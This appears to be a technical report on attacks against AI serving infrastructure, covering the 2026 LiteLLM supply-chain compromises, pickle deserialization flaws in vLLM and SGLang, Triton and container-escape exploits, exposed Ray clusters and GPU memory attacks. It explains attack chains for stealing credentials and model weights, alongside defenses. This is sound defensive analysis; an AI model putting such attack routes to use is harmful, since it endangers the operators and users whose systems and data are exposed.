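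The assumption of independence is poor because packages share maintainers, build services and publishing platforms. In the extreme case, all 150 packages would depend on a single account, with a 0.1% chance each year that someone breaks into it. The chance of at least one compromise in a year would then be 0.1% rather than 14%, but a break-in would poison all 150 packages. Shared accounts therefore make compromises rarer but much larger, without changing the average of 0.15 poisoned packages per year.

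Malware that spreads between packages also changes the figures. This calculation keeps the 0.1% chance of a direct attack on each package and assumes that whenever at least one package is compromised, every other package has a 5% chance of being infected through stolen credentials. The chance that at least one package is compromised is still 14%, because the infection has to start somewhere. But the risk to each package rises from 0.1% to about 0.8%, and the average number of poisoned packages per year rises from 0.15 to about 1.2. In reality, the infection can also arrive from software outside the project's own list, as it did at Intercom.

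Attackers also favor packages that have millions of downloads or that usually run next to valuable credentials. LiteLLM has millions of downloads, and companies install it to hold their keys to many AI services.

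## LiteLLM: two poisoned releases in 2026

LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests between a company's applications and the models they use. It does not train models or load their weights. Applications write every request in the format of OpenAI's interface, and LiteLLM translates it for whichever service will answer. The project advertises access to more than 100 models. A company can also connect LiteLLM to its own vLLM servers.

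Developers can run LiteLLM as a library inside one application or as a proxy, which is a separate server that a whole company can share. The proxy stores the company's keys to AI services in a database, so employees can use the models without having the keys, but an attacker then needs to break into only one machine to steal them. In March 2026, LiteLLM also reported a bug that could write credentials from request headers into its logs in readable form.

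Someone who steals these keys cannot download a commercial model's weights, but can run the model at the victim's expense. Weights are at risk if the gateway's machine can also reach systems that hold them, such as cloud storage or a cluster that serves the company's own models.

### March: from a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack started with Trivy, a program from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. Many projects run Trivy in their build systems, where it can often read the same secrets as the rest of the job. According to the security company Trend Micro, an attacker stole an access token in late February through a misconfigured job in Trivy's own build system. GitHub starts this type of job when an outsider proposes a change, and gives it access to the project's secrets.

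Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March, but it took a few days to replace its credentials and did not cancel all the old ones at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua's explanation that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new secrets. On 19 March TeamPCP, the group that claimed the PyTorch Lightning attack six weeks later, took over Trivy's releases. It published a malicious version, 0.69.4, and changed 76 of the 77 release tags of the GitHub component that runs Trivy. A tag is a label, such as a version number, that points to one state of the code, and anyone with enough access can point it to another.

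LiteLLM's build system installed the newest Trivy on every run without checking a version number or a hash, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. The malicious version of Trivy sent out the credentials it found there, including a PyPI publishing token. TeamPCP used the token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and 1.82.8 at 10:52, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. Neither version had a matching release in LiteLLM's GitHub repository.

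Both versions had malware in the proxy's main module, and it ran when a program imported that module. A developer who used LiteLLM only as a library might never have triggered it. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that 1.82.8 also contained a file named litellm_init.pth. Python reads .pth files whenever it starts, mainly to learn which extra folders contain modules. It also executes any line in them that begins with "import", so that tools can run setup code early. The malware in this file therefore ran with every Python program in the same environment, whether or not the program used LiteLLM. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says the malware ran on installation. That is nearly right for 1.82.8, because pip is a Python program and the next pip command would have triggered the malware.

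The .pth file also led to the attack's discovery. The malware started another Python process to do its work, and that process read the same file and started another, until the machine ran out of memory. This happened to Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, who traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* calls the crash an unintended side effect, so the attackers might have gone unnoticed for longer with more careful programming.

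The attackers tried to slow the response by flooding the GitHub discussion of the malware with automated comments and using stolen maintainer accounts to close it, according to Integrity360. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* found that they also made 70 of the company's private repositories public.

The malware collected login keys, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. On a Kubernetes cluster, it also tried to start a container with administrator rights on every machine, according to the security company Endor Labs, quoted in TechRadar's *Top LLM PyPl package compromised to steal user details*. The container is the greatest concern for a company that serves its own models, because it can usually read the memory of other programs on its machine, including an inference engine. A confidential virtual machine does not prevent this if it is one of the cluster's machines,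 because the malicious container then starts inside it.

In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that another company, CloudSEK, counted close to 2,500 exposed organizations. Data from these organizations may have leaked, but nobody has shown that attackers went on to break into all of them.

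### How many people downloaded the March versions

Published estimates of downloads range from 47,000 to 500,000. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that Daniel Hnyk found 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes in PyPI's public download data. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* says the packages were online for about 40 minutes, but PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads and gave the time from upload to quarantine as 2 hours and 32 minutes.

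PyPI's longer period fits the rest of the record better. LiteLLM says the upload happened at 10:39, and Integrity360 puts McMahon's discovery at 11:48, already 69 minutes later. The download rates are fairly close, at about 1,020 a minute in Hnyk's count and 780 in PyPI's, so the longer period explains most of the difference between the totals.

The figure of 500,000 comes from TechRadar, which attributes it to "some sources". PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or about 258,000 times in 152 minutes. Even if nobody had asked for an older version, 500,000 malicious downloads would be very unlikely, so the higher figure may be a count of something else. None of these figures is a count of people, because one build system may download the same package many times a day, and a company's internal copy of the index may download it once for all its employees.

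### October: malware from the official pipeline

LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline after the March attack. It moved tests and security scans into isolated environments and put releases in a separate repository, which made it harder for a malicious scanner to reach the publishing credentials. It also stopped using long-lived credentials to publish on PyPI and began signing its Docker container images. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, an article in a German trade magazine, adds that only one account could publish, and that it was tied to a particular office laptop.

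The attacker got in through another system, a deployment of LiteLLM's experimental platform for AI agents. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the October release to a master key for that deployment, which somebody had committed to a public repository in May. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* details LiteLLM's analysis. The team noticed the leak and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. The attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak.

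Proposing code changes on GitHub requires few permissions, but the agent platform did it with a token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and gave access to every repository. The attacker copied this token and used it to run jobs that stole similar tokens from two engineers.

LiteLLM had also relaxed the laptop rule earlier in the week of the release so that two engineers could send daily fixes to customers. Any two engineers could then start and approve a release between them, and the attacker had tokens for three accounts. On 21 October the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the protection on the release code and change the release job. The changed job took its source code from "Berri-AI/litellm", an attacker-controlled copy, instead of the genuine "BerriAI/litellm". The attacker used a second account to approve the release and the third to delete the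 job records.

According to LiteLLM, the pipeline then "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0. The malicious package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The malicious image was on Docker Hub, the main public registry for containers, from 11:46 to 14:20, and on GitHub's registry until 13:51. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads from PyPI, a figure that excludes the Docker images.

News reports from the first two days give a different cause. LiteLLM initially believed that the attacker had found the tokens in the logs of an internal gateway, probably after getting in through a recently patched flaw. On 23 October it published the analysis that traces the attack to the leaked master key, and said that parts of the earlier account were inaccurate or incomplete.

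The October malware also ran whenever Python started. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* reports that the attacker added three files to the package without changing the application's code. Even running pip to check for the bad version would start the malware, so LiteLLM told users to delete the files before running Python. According to Wiz, the malware searched the proxy's database for stored keys to AI services. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing which models could be run with stolen Amazon cloud credentials.

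A smaller share of users seems to have taken the newest version in October than in March. Wiz's figures give about 485 downloads a minute for the malicious October release. TecnoAndroid puts LiteLLM's normal downloads at 92 million a month, or about 2,100 a minute, so roughly 23% of downloads were of the malicious version. The same calculation for March gives about 46%. Both attacks came on a weekday at nearly the same hour. More users may have pinned their versions after March, but the figures come from different datasets and are not strong evidence of that.

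### Pinned versions and hashes

Pinning a dependency means naming the exact version to install. A project that had pinned LiteLLM 1.82.6 before the March attack, or 1.106.2 before the October one, would have kept installing a clean package. But Hnyk found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions. Library authors have a reason to avoid pinning, because a user cannot install two libraries together if they require different versions of LiteLLM. The developer of the final application therefore has to pin the versions, including those of transitive dependencies.

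A version tag doesn't guarantee which code a user gets, because the tag can be changed to point to different code. TeamPCP did this to Trivy's GitHub component, so people who requested a specific tag got malicious code. Docker tags such as "latest" and "main-stable" also moved to the malicious image in October. LiteLLM's rebuilt pipeline prevented changes to release tags after publication, but the tag for 1.107.0 pointed to malware from the start.

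A lock file closes this gap by listing every package with its version and hash, so that the installer rejects any file that differs from the one the developer locked. PyPI advises developers to use one. If LiteLLM had checked Trivy against the hash of an earlier release, its build system would have refused version 0.69.4. But a developer who created a new lock file at noon on 21 October could have recorded the hash of the malicious package, and the installer would then have accepted only that package.

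Pinning a version also means keeping its flaws. After the March attack, TechRadar advised users to go back to version 1.82.3 or 1.82.6. In April LiteLLM disclosed a flaw in versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, in the code that checks a caller's key. It let an attacker insert commands to LiteLLM's database, which holds the keys to other services. Anyone who followed TechRadar's advice and then stopped updating avoided the malware but kept this flaw.

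### Delayed updates

PyPI also recommends a "cooldown", a setting that makes pip ignore packages published in the last few days. Even a one-day delay would have blocked all three malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, as well as the malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for telephone software that TeamPCP poisoned three days after LiteLLM in March. PyPI quarantined Telnyx after 3 hours and 42 minutes. The setting does not apply to Docker images, so their users would need a similar rule.

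A cooldown works only if somebody finds the malware while everyone else is waiting. In March, a user found it after their computer crashed. If all users had waited three days, the crash would have come three days later. October was more encouraging because, according to TecnoAndroid, several security companies detected the malicious release within six minutes of publication, without relying on a victim to notice it. PyPI still took over an hour and a half to remove it. Malware that stays inactive for a week and looks like ordinary code might get past both the scanners and the delay.

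Waiting also delays security fixes. PyPI suggests making exceptions for these, and two common update tools do so by default. LiteLLM worries that attackers with AI agents can study a published fix and attack people who have not installed it yet, so on 12 November it opened a private registry through which it plans to give customers fixes for the worst flaws before publishing them. Until a fix is published, users outside the registry remain exposed and have no announcement to warn them.

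### Short-lived publishing credentials

The PyPI token that TeamPCP stole in March worked from any computer until someone cancelled it. PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishing, avoids stored tokens. When a release job starts on GitHub, GitHub signs a statement that identifies the repository and the job. If the statement matches what the project's maintainers have registered, PyPI issues a token that soon expires.

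With this in place, TeamPCP could not have taken a token from LiteLLM's build system in March and used it later. The malicious scanner might still have requested a fresh token if it ran in a job with permission to publish, so it also mattered that LiteLLM separated scanning from releases.

In October PyPI issued a token to the registered job in the registered repository, as designed, so the attacker did not need to steal a PyPI credential. Trusted Publishing had made the GitHub accounts the target instead, and the GitHub tokens were long-lived. The owner's token still worked 11 days after the attacker copied it.

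PyPI also suggests that projects require a review from a GitHub account before each release. By then, LiteLLM required one engineer to start a release and another to approve it. That rule works only if an attacker doesn't control both engineers' accounts. An attacker with both tokens could start a release and approve it, much as the intruders in PyTorch's build system might have done with its two automated accounts.

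### What the signature on version 1.107.0 showed

To sign a Docker image, the pipeline computes the image's hash and signs it with a private key. Users check the signature with the public key. A valid signature means that the pipeline signed the image and nobody has altered it since, and both were true of the malicious image in October. When LiteLLM announced the new pipeline, it hoped users could be confident that releases were "safe and from us", but a signature can support only the claim about where a release came from.

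LiteLLM also planned to publish signed provenance, a statement of how and from what source a release was built. This would have helped in March because the malicious packages did not come from LiteLLM's pipeline, so a user who expected a statement would have noticed that it was missing. The check works only if earlier releases had one.

Whether provenance could have exposed the October release depends on what the statement records. The release job ran in the genuine BerriAI repository but fetched the attacker's source code partway through. A statement recording only where the job ran would have listed the genuine repository. A statement recording everything the job fetched would have included "Berri-AI", but someone would still have had to notice the extra hyphen or have a program compare the name with an approved list. Provenance could also identify the exact version of the release job,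 so a user who accepted only reviewed versions would have rejected the attacker's altered job.

Comparing the package with the public source code could have exposed both attacks. In March the malicious code was missing from GitHub, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, and in October the official source for 1.107.0 was also clean. When a package is mostly readable Python, a program can do much of this comparison by listing the files found only in the package. Compiled code is harder to compare because it needs the kind of independent rebuild described for PyTorch. An attacker with the owner's token could also have added the malware to the public source. It would then have passed the comparison, but more people might have seen it.

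LiteLLM has since changed how it signs releases. Its *Docker Image Security Guide* says that since 15 November the pipeline has had no stored signing key and instead gets a short-lived certificate for each release. This prevents anyone from copying the key and signing files elsewhere, but it would not have stopped the October attack, in which the pipeline signed for the attacker. On 23 November LiteLLM announced that the security company Trail of Bits had helped it harden the software and that more fixes were coming.

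### Keeping the gateway away from the weights

After the March attack, Jim Fan, a director of AI at Nvidia, argued for small, purpose-built programs in place of long chains of dependencies, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*. LiteLLM itself benefited from this approach in May, when attackers poisoned the AI company Mistral's Python package. LiteLLM used its own code to send requests to Mistral instead of that package, so the attack did not affect it. But a company that drops LiteLLM has to write and maintain such code for every service it uses.

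Changing where the gateway runs is easier. If a model's owner had put LiteLLM in the same confidential virtual machine as the inference engine, and released the weights' decryption key to any image that contained properly signed software, version 1.107.0 would have passed the check and run beside the weights. The gateway only needs to send requests to the engine over a network, so the owner can run it in a separate virtual machine with no access to the weights or their key. Malware in the gateway could still steal prompts and credentials for other services, but it would have to break into the inference engine to reach the weights.

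## vLLM and Nvidia's server software: flaws in the serving stack

An inference engine for a large model is a group of programs that exchange messages, often across several servers. Some of the worst flaws in these engines have been in the code that receives the messages.

### How vLLM divides a model

vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes three main kinds of process. An API server receives requests over the web and turns their text into tokens. An engine core decides which requests to run next and manages the KV cache, which holds intermediate results so that the model need not process earlier tokens again. Each GPU has a worker process that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. A server with four GPUs normally runs six processes: one API server, one engine core and four workers. If an operator runs four copies of a model on eight GPUs, vLLM starts 17, because each copy adds an API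 server and an engine core, and a coordinator balances the load between them.

Operators split a model across GPUs when it is too big for one. vLLM's example is a model with 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights need at least eleven H100s. A typical server holds eight, so this model needs two servers and a network between them. Each of the 16 GPUs then loads about 50 gigabytes of weights and has about 30 gigabytes left for the KV cache and other working data.

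Tensor parallelism splits a model by dividing every layer among the GPUs. Suppose part of a layer multiplies the inputs 3 and 2 by the weights 4 and 5 and adds the results. One GPU holds the 4 and computes 12, another holds the 5 and computes 10, and they exchange results to get 22. According to *vLLM Serving*, every GPU takes part in every pass through the model. With pipeline parallelism, each GPU instead holds a block of consecutive layers and sends its output to the GPU with the next block. According to vLLM, this requires less communication, because data moves only once per block.

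Operators often start workers on several servers with Ray, a system for running Python programs across many machines. According to Ray's *Architecture overview*, Ray tries to keep the GPUs that share layers on the same server. A model that spans servers still depends on a network connection between its parts.

### Internal channels without authentication

vLLM's *Security* describes all communication between machines as "insecure by default" and tells operators to put the machines on an isolated network. Some of this traffic goes through PyTorch's functions for distributed computing, which send messages unencrypted and accept connections from anywhere. PyTorch's developers intended these functions for internal networks only and left out authorization for performance reasons.

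Performance is a fairly good reason not to encrypt traffic between GPUs. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs exchange results at every layer for every token, so even a small delay in each exchange slows the whole model. Performance is a weaker reason not to authenticate, because two machines could check each other's identity once, when they connect.

Operators therefore have to protect these channels with a firewall, and software defaults can leave the channels more exposed than operators intend. A vLLM service that moved the KV cache between machines let the operator specify a private network address. But OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567* explains that PyTorch by default listened on all the machine's network interfaces, whatever address the operator gave. The service also deserialized messages unsafely, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the server.

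vLLM's public interface also has gaps. An operator can require a key for requests, but vLLM checks it only at web addresses with certain prefixes. Another address, provided for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker, gives access to the same model without a key. Other unprotected addresses let a caller pause the server or update the model's weights. The vLLM project advises operators to put the server behind a proxy that forwards only the kinds of request they have explicitly allowed.

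Attestation would not reveal such a change to the weights, because the change happens after the measurement. vLLM's cache directories create a similar problem. They hold compiled GPU code and other files, which vLLM loads without checking their integrity, even though some are in formats that can run code. If a confidential virtual machine kept a cache directory on unprotected storage supplied by the host, the host's administrators could alter a file and get their own code into the TEE.

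### ShadowMQ: one flaw in six projects

In November 2025, Oligo Security, which sells software that detects attacks on running programs, reported nearly identical unsafe code in inference software from several organizations. The code used ZeroMQ, a messaging library that vLLM's processes also use to communicate. ZeroMQ's Python version has a function that receives a message and deserializes it with pickle, so anyone who can send a message can run code.

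Oligo first noticed the function in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for its Llama models, where the connections required no authentication. It then found the same pattern in other projects and named it ShadowMQ. Developers had copied code from one project to another, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang, another widely used open-source engine, began with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both for its Max Server.

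| Software | Developer | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | Meta | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | Open-source project | Made a new engine without the flaw the default |
| TensorRT-LLM | Nvidia | Added authentication of messages |
| Max Server | Modular | Replaced pickle with msgpack |
| SGLang | Open-source project | Incomplete fixes |
| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft (research software) | No fix |

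JSON and msgpack, like safetensors, hold only plain data. Nvidia chose a different remedy. The sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, and the recipient checks the code before using the message. This stops outsiders who don't have the key, but it does less against an intruder who already controls one machine in the cluster, because that machine has the key.

Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed, but vLLM's maintainers said in an advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), that they had "decided not to fix this issue" because the fix would be invasive and the old engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0. The flaw affected only the old engine, and only when it used tensor parallelism across several servers, a setup they thought uncommon.

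In vLLM, the secondary servers connect to a primary server and deserialize what it sends. To exploit the flaw, an attacker would normally have to control the primary server first or redirect traffic on the network. That makes the flaw less alarming than one that can be exploited directly from the internet, but it could still help someone steal a large model. If vLLM runs a 405-billion-weight model on two servers, the primary holds only half of the weights, and the flaw gives access to the server with the other half.

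Each case's severity depends largely on who can reach the channel. The Hacker News (2025) gives two severity scores for the Meta flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. Oligo found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet and said some clearly belonged to working inference servers. Many of the others may be unrelated to AI, because ZeroMQ is a general-purpose library.

Oligo attributes the copying to competition rather than carelessness. Open-source AI projects compete on speed, so developers borrow fast components from each other. They can miss one unsafe line among a thousand copied ones, and the documentation for functions like ZeroMQ's rarely warns about security.

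### SGLang and the NEAR AI breach

Igor Stepansky of Orca Security found two more such channels in SGLang in February 2026. Both accepted messages without authentication and deserialized them with pickle. One was in the module for generating images and other media, and the other was in a feature that runs part of a model separately. Operators had to enable these features, so an ordinary text-only server was not at risk. SGLang had a setting for the media channel's listening address, but the code ignored it and listened on every network interface. Orca counted more than 20 places where SGLang loaded data with pickle.

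SGLang's maintainers did not reply to Orca or to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws. CERT/CC therefore wrote its own patch. The patch restricted the media channel to programs on the same machine and switched its messages to msgpack, but it still used pickle to decode any message that was not valid msgpack. An attacker could still have sent a pickle message, so most of the protection came from the restriction on connections.

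The SGLang flaws became public on 12 March without an official fix. By 7 April, CERT/CC's *SGLang (sglang) is vulnerable to code execution attacks via unsafe pickle deserialization* listed version 0.5.10 as the fix.

Another SGLang flaw followed on 20 April. A model file often includes a chat template, which sets how a conversation is formatted before it goes to the model. SGLang processed these templates with Jinja2, a text-template tool that PyTorch also uses, without limiting what they could do. According to CERT/CC, a malicious template could run code when a server used the model to rank documents. The file was in GGUF, which does not use pickle, so switching to a safer format for the weights would not have prevented the attack.

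The Hacker News (2026) reports that vLLM fixed the same kind of flaw late in 2025, and that a Python package for another engine, llama.cpp, fixed one earlier. ShadowMQ spread because projects copied each other's code, but here a fix in one project did not lead to a fix in the next. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists SGLang versions before 0.5.11 as affected.

In November, an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang at NEAR AI, which ran it on protected hardware. NEAR AI is the AI branch of the NEAR cryptocurrency project and offers inference inside a confidential-computing environment. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the attacker ran code on one inference server and used it to reach an internal system behind a discontinued chat feature. The attacker downloaded names, email addresses and some billing information for about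 100 users, and also accessed 18 AI agents and their chat histories on an older system outside the confidential environment.

On 8 November the attacker could have watched the compromised server process users' requests, including those in confidential mode. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had accessed uploaded files or stored private conversations. The company said confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment".

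NEAR AI publishes the code, dependencies and settings of its confidential service so that outsiders can verify what it runs. Customers who checked would have confirmed which version of SGLang the server ran, but that version turned out to be vulnerable. The Block does not report any theft of model weights, although code running inside the serving engine can usually read them too.

NEAR AI patched all its inference servers and replaced the affected credentials. It now plans to analyse the inference software and the services around the TEE as rigorously as the TEE itself.

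### Attacks through ordinary requests

A firewall can block an internal channel but not the requests that a public service has to accept from its users. In February 2026, vLLM disclosed that a link to a malicious video could let a user run code on a server whose model accepted video. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes two flaws that an attacker had to combine.

The first flaw was that vLLM, when sent an invalid image, returned an error message from the image library Pillow that contained a real memory address. Operating systems put a program's data at random addresses so that attackers cannot predict where to find it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, the leaked address reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from 4 billion to about eight. The second flaw, in the media libraries OpenCV and FFmpeg, let an attacker use a crafted JPEG 2000 image to write past the end of the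 memory reserved for it.

The JPEG 2000 decoder was part of the engine's trusted computing base, even though few people send JPEG 2000 images to a chatbot. Requiring an API key did not prevent the attack. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw, and Orca Security said at the time that nobody had publicly confirmed any exploitation.

An attack on Nvidia's Triton Inference Server also began with an error message that leaked information. The server is unrelated to the Triton compiler that PyTorch and vLLM use. It can run models from any major framework, and it sends each request to a "backend", a component for one type of model. The Python backend is one of the most popular, and several others depend on it.

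Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* (August 2025) explains how three flaws could let an outsider take over the server. Triton's Python backend consists of two processes that exchange data through a shared region of memory with a secret name. An oversized request produced an error message that included the name. Users can also give Triton the name of their own shared region, to avoid sending large inputs and outputs over the network. Triton did not check whether the named region belonged to the user or to the server, so an attacker who had the secret name could read and alter the backend's internal data. Wiz said this could lead to full control of the server and theft of its models, but withheld the details of the last step.

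Severity scores for single flaws can understate the risk of attackers combining them. BeyondMachines scores one of the three flaws in the Wiz attack at 5.9. It also lists 17 Triton flaws that Nvidia fixed across versions 25.05 to 25.07. In the same month, Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write* (2025) described another flaw in Triton's internal messages. Combined with other flaws, it could let an outsider run code with full administrator rights.

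Several of vLLM's other flaws in 2026 were security checks that failed:

- Attackers could bypass the API key in versions from 0.3.0 until 0.22.0, because the web library Starlette placed too much trust in the web server beneath it, as OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) explains.
- Users can forbid vLLM to run Python code that comes with a model. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944*, the code for two model families ignored this choice. vLLM had fixed the same problem twice before in other parts of the program.
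- One check on model files used Python's "assert" statement, which Python skips when it runs in optimized mode. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) says that a malicious model could then run code on the server.

In October, *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reported a flaw that lets outsiders exhaust a server's memory. The flaw can stop the service but does not expose the weights.

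A user can also learn about other users' prompts without breaking into the server, by timing its answers. vLLM saves time by reusing the KV cache when two prompts start with the same text, so an answer begins sooner if somebody has recently sent the same opening. An attacker can guess the opening of another user's prompt, send the guess and measure the delay. According to vLLM, researchers could distinguish cached from uncached openings almost perfectly when the shared text was only eight tokens long. Memory encryption does not prevent this, because the attacker measures only how long the server takes to answer. vLLM lets operators give each customer a secret value that keeps their cached text separate, but caching then saves less time.

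### Ray clusters on the public internet

Ray relies on a trusted network even more than vLLM does. Anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster's dashboard can submit a job, and a job can be any program. In late 2023, three groups of security researchers reported five flaws to Anyscale, the company that develops Ray. Anyscale fixed four and disputed the fifth, the lack of authorization for jobs, because Ray is meant to run users' code. In its documentation, the company told operators to enforce security outside the cluster and to run Ray only on a safe network with trusted code.

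Many operators had not done so. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, published in 2024, describes hundreds of clusters that attackers had taken over in a campaign Oligo called ShadowRay. The earliest evidence dated from 5 September 2023. Most of the clusters were running software that mined cryptocurrency for the attackers or gave them continuing remote access. Oligo also found database passwords, login keys, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face and the payment company Stripe. Oligo says attackers could have stolen or altered the models on these machines, but it does not describe a confirmed theft of weights.

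Oligo valued the machines and computing power at almost a billion dollars. The most expensive machine in its comparison cost $858,480 a year to rent, so a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 of them for a year. The figure is best read as a rough estimate of the hardware's rental value, because it doesn't measure what the victims lost.

Anyscale's position is consistent, since Ray is meant to run code and a firewall can restrict who uses it. But Oligo found that Ray's deployment guides encouraged people to make the dashboard accessible over the network. Because Anyscale disputed the flaw, many scanning tools ignored it, so operators who relied on those tools had no warning. Neil Carpenter of Orca Security said in eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability* that Ray could at least have blocked connections from outside the immediate network by default. That would have protected people who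 had not read the documentation and left Ray's main function intact.

Anyscale accepted that Ray needed authorization eventually but postponed it because the change was complex and could break existing programs. GitLab now lists Ray's documentation page on token authentication among its references for the flaw. Meanwhile, attackers began a second campaign, ShadowRay 2.0. BeyondMachines reports that researchers found more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. The number compromised is presumably much smaller. According to Cyberwarzone's *ShadowRay 2.0*, the attackers used hijacked clusters to attack others.

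An exposed Ray cluster also endangers a vLLM deployment that runs on it. vLLM treats every machine in the cluster as equally trusted. When it starts workers on other machines through Ray, it copies most of the main process's environment variables to them, which may include cloud storage keys. Running every machine as a TEE would not solve the problem, because Ray would still accept an outsider's job and run it inside the TEE.

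### Discovery and repair

Nvidia acknowledged Wiz's report on Triton within a day and published the patches 81 days after receiving it. SGLang took about two months to fix the two pickle channels. CERT/CC had a proposed patch ready 26 days after Stepansky's report, so that delay came mainly from the maintainers' failure to respond.

It is hard to tell whether AI-assisted bug-finding has changed how quickly flaws are found. Orca credits Stepansky with finding the SGLang flaws, and Wiz names six people for its work on Triton. Neither account mentions an AI tool, but researchers don't have to say whether they used one. A rise in reported flaws would not settle the question either, because vLLM and SGLang keep adding features and support for new models, and the added code may contain new flaws.

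AI may also be adding flaws. Oligo observed that code-generation tools such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples, including unsafe ones, because they learned from code that people use. An AI tool that wrote patches would not have helped much with SGLang in March, because a patch already existed and nobody had merged it. Such a tool might help more with incomplete fixes, such as vLLM's, by searching the rest of a program for the same mistake.

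### From a container to the host

Engines usually run in containers. A container cannot use an Nvidia GPU without help from the host, which Nvidia's Container Toolkit provides. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a small program on the host, with administrator rights, to connect the container to the driver and the GPU. A flaw in this program can let someone inside the container take over the host.

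Wiz disclosed one such flaw in 2024 and another in 2025. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that, in the 2025 case, the program on the host inherited environment variables from the container's image. With a three-line container file, the image's creator could use these variables to make the program load a malicious library, which ran with the program's rights. The Hacker News (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.0 and quotes Nvidia's warning that an attacker could run code with elevated permissions.

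Nvidia published its bulletin on 15 July 2025, 59 days after it received the report. The flaw affected every version of the toolkit up to 1.17.7, but versions before 1.17.5 were vulnerable in only one operating mode.

The attack worked even if the host was not reachable from the internet, because the malicious code arrived in the image. An attacker could rent space on a shared GPU service and upload such an image, or poison an image that other people trust, as happened with LiteLLM in October 2026.

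If the GPU is unprotected, an attacker who controls the host can read users' requests, the model's answers and the decrypted weights, which the driver can copy from the GPU's memory. An H100 can send its server about 64 gigabytes a second, so copying all 80 gigabytes of its memory could take less than two seconds.

Sending the weights out of the data centre takes longer. At 10 gigabits a second, vLLM's 810-gigabyte example model would take about 11 minutes. An attacker might not need to copy the weights from the GPU if the host also has the credentials for the storage system where the owner keeps them.

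Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and recommends at least one stronger form of isolation, such as virtual machines. If each customer has a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from a container controls only that customer's operating system. Making the virtual machine confidential does not protect the customer's other containers inside it from a malicious container like the one in the March attack on LiteLLM.

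### Leftover data and flipped bits in GPU memory

Customers who share a GPU may be able to read each other's data without taking over the host. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits described LeftoverLocals, a flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, an attacker could collect about 5.5 megabytes each time the GPU ran a task. This added up to about 181 megabytes over one query to a language model with 7 billion weights, enough to reconstruct the model's answer accurately. Trail of Bits did not find the flaw in Nvidia's GPUs.

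GPUHammer, an attack that University of Toronto researchers published in July 2025, changes data instead of reading it. It is a version of Rowhammer, in which a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. The researchers produced eight flips on an Nvidia A6000. In one test, a single flip reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

One bit can matter this much because of how computers store fractions. A common two-byte format uses five bits for the exponent, the power of two that sets a weight's size. Flipping the highest of these bits from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, and the calculations that use it produce nonsense.

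Nvidia recommended turning on error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so that the GPU can detect and repair a single flipped bit. The Toronto researchers found that this slowed the A6000 by up to 10% and reduced its usable memory by 6.25%, or about 3 of its 48 gigabytes.

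## Nvidia's GPUs: how a protected accelerator works

On an H100 in its ordinary mode, an attacker who controls the host can copy the weights out of the GPU's memory within seconds. Nvidia designed its confidential-computing mode to prevent this. It introduced the mode with its Hopper GPUs, which include the H100, and the newer Blackwell GPUs also have it.

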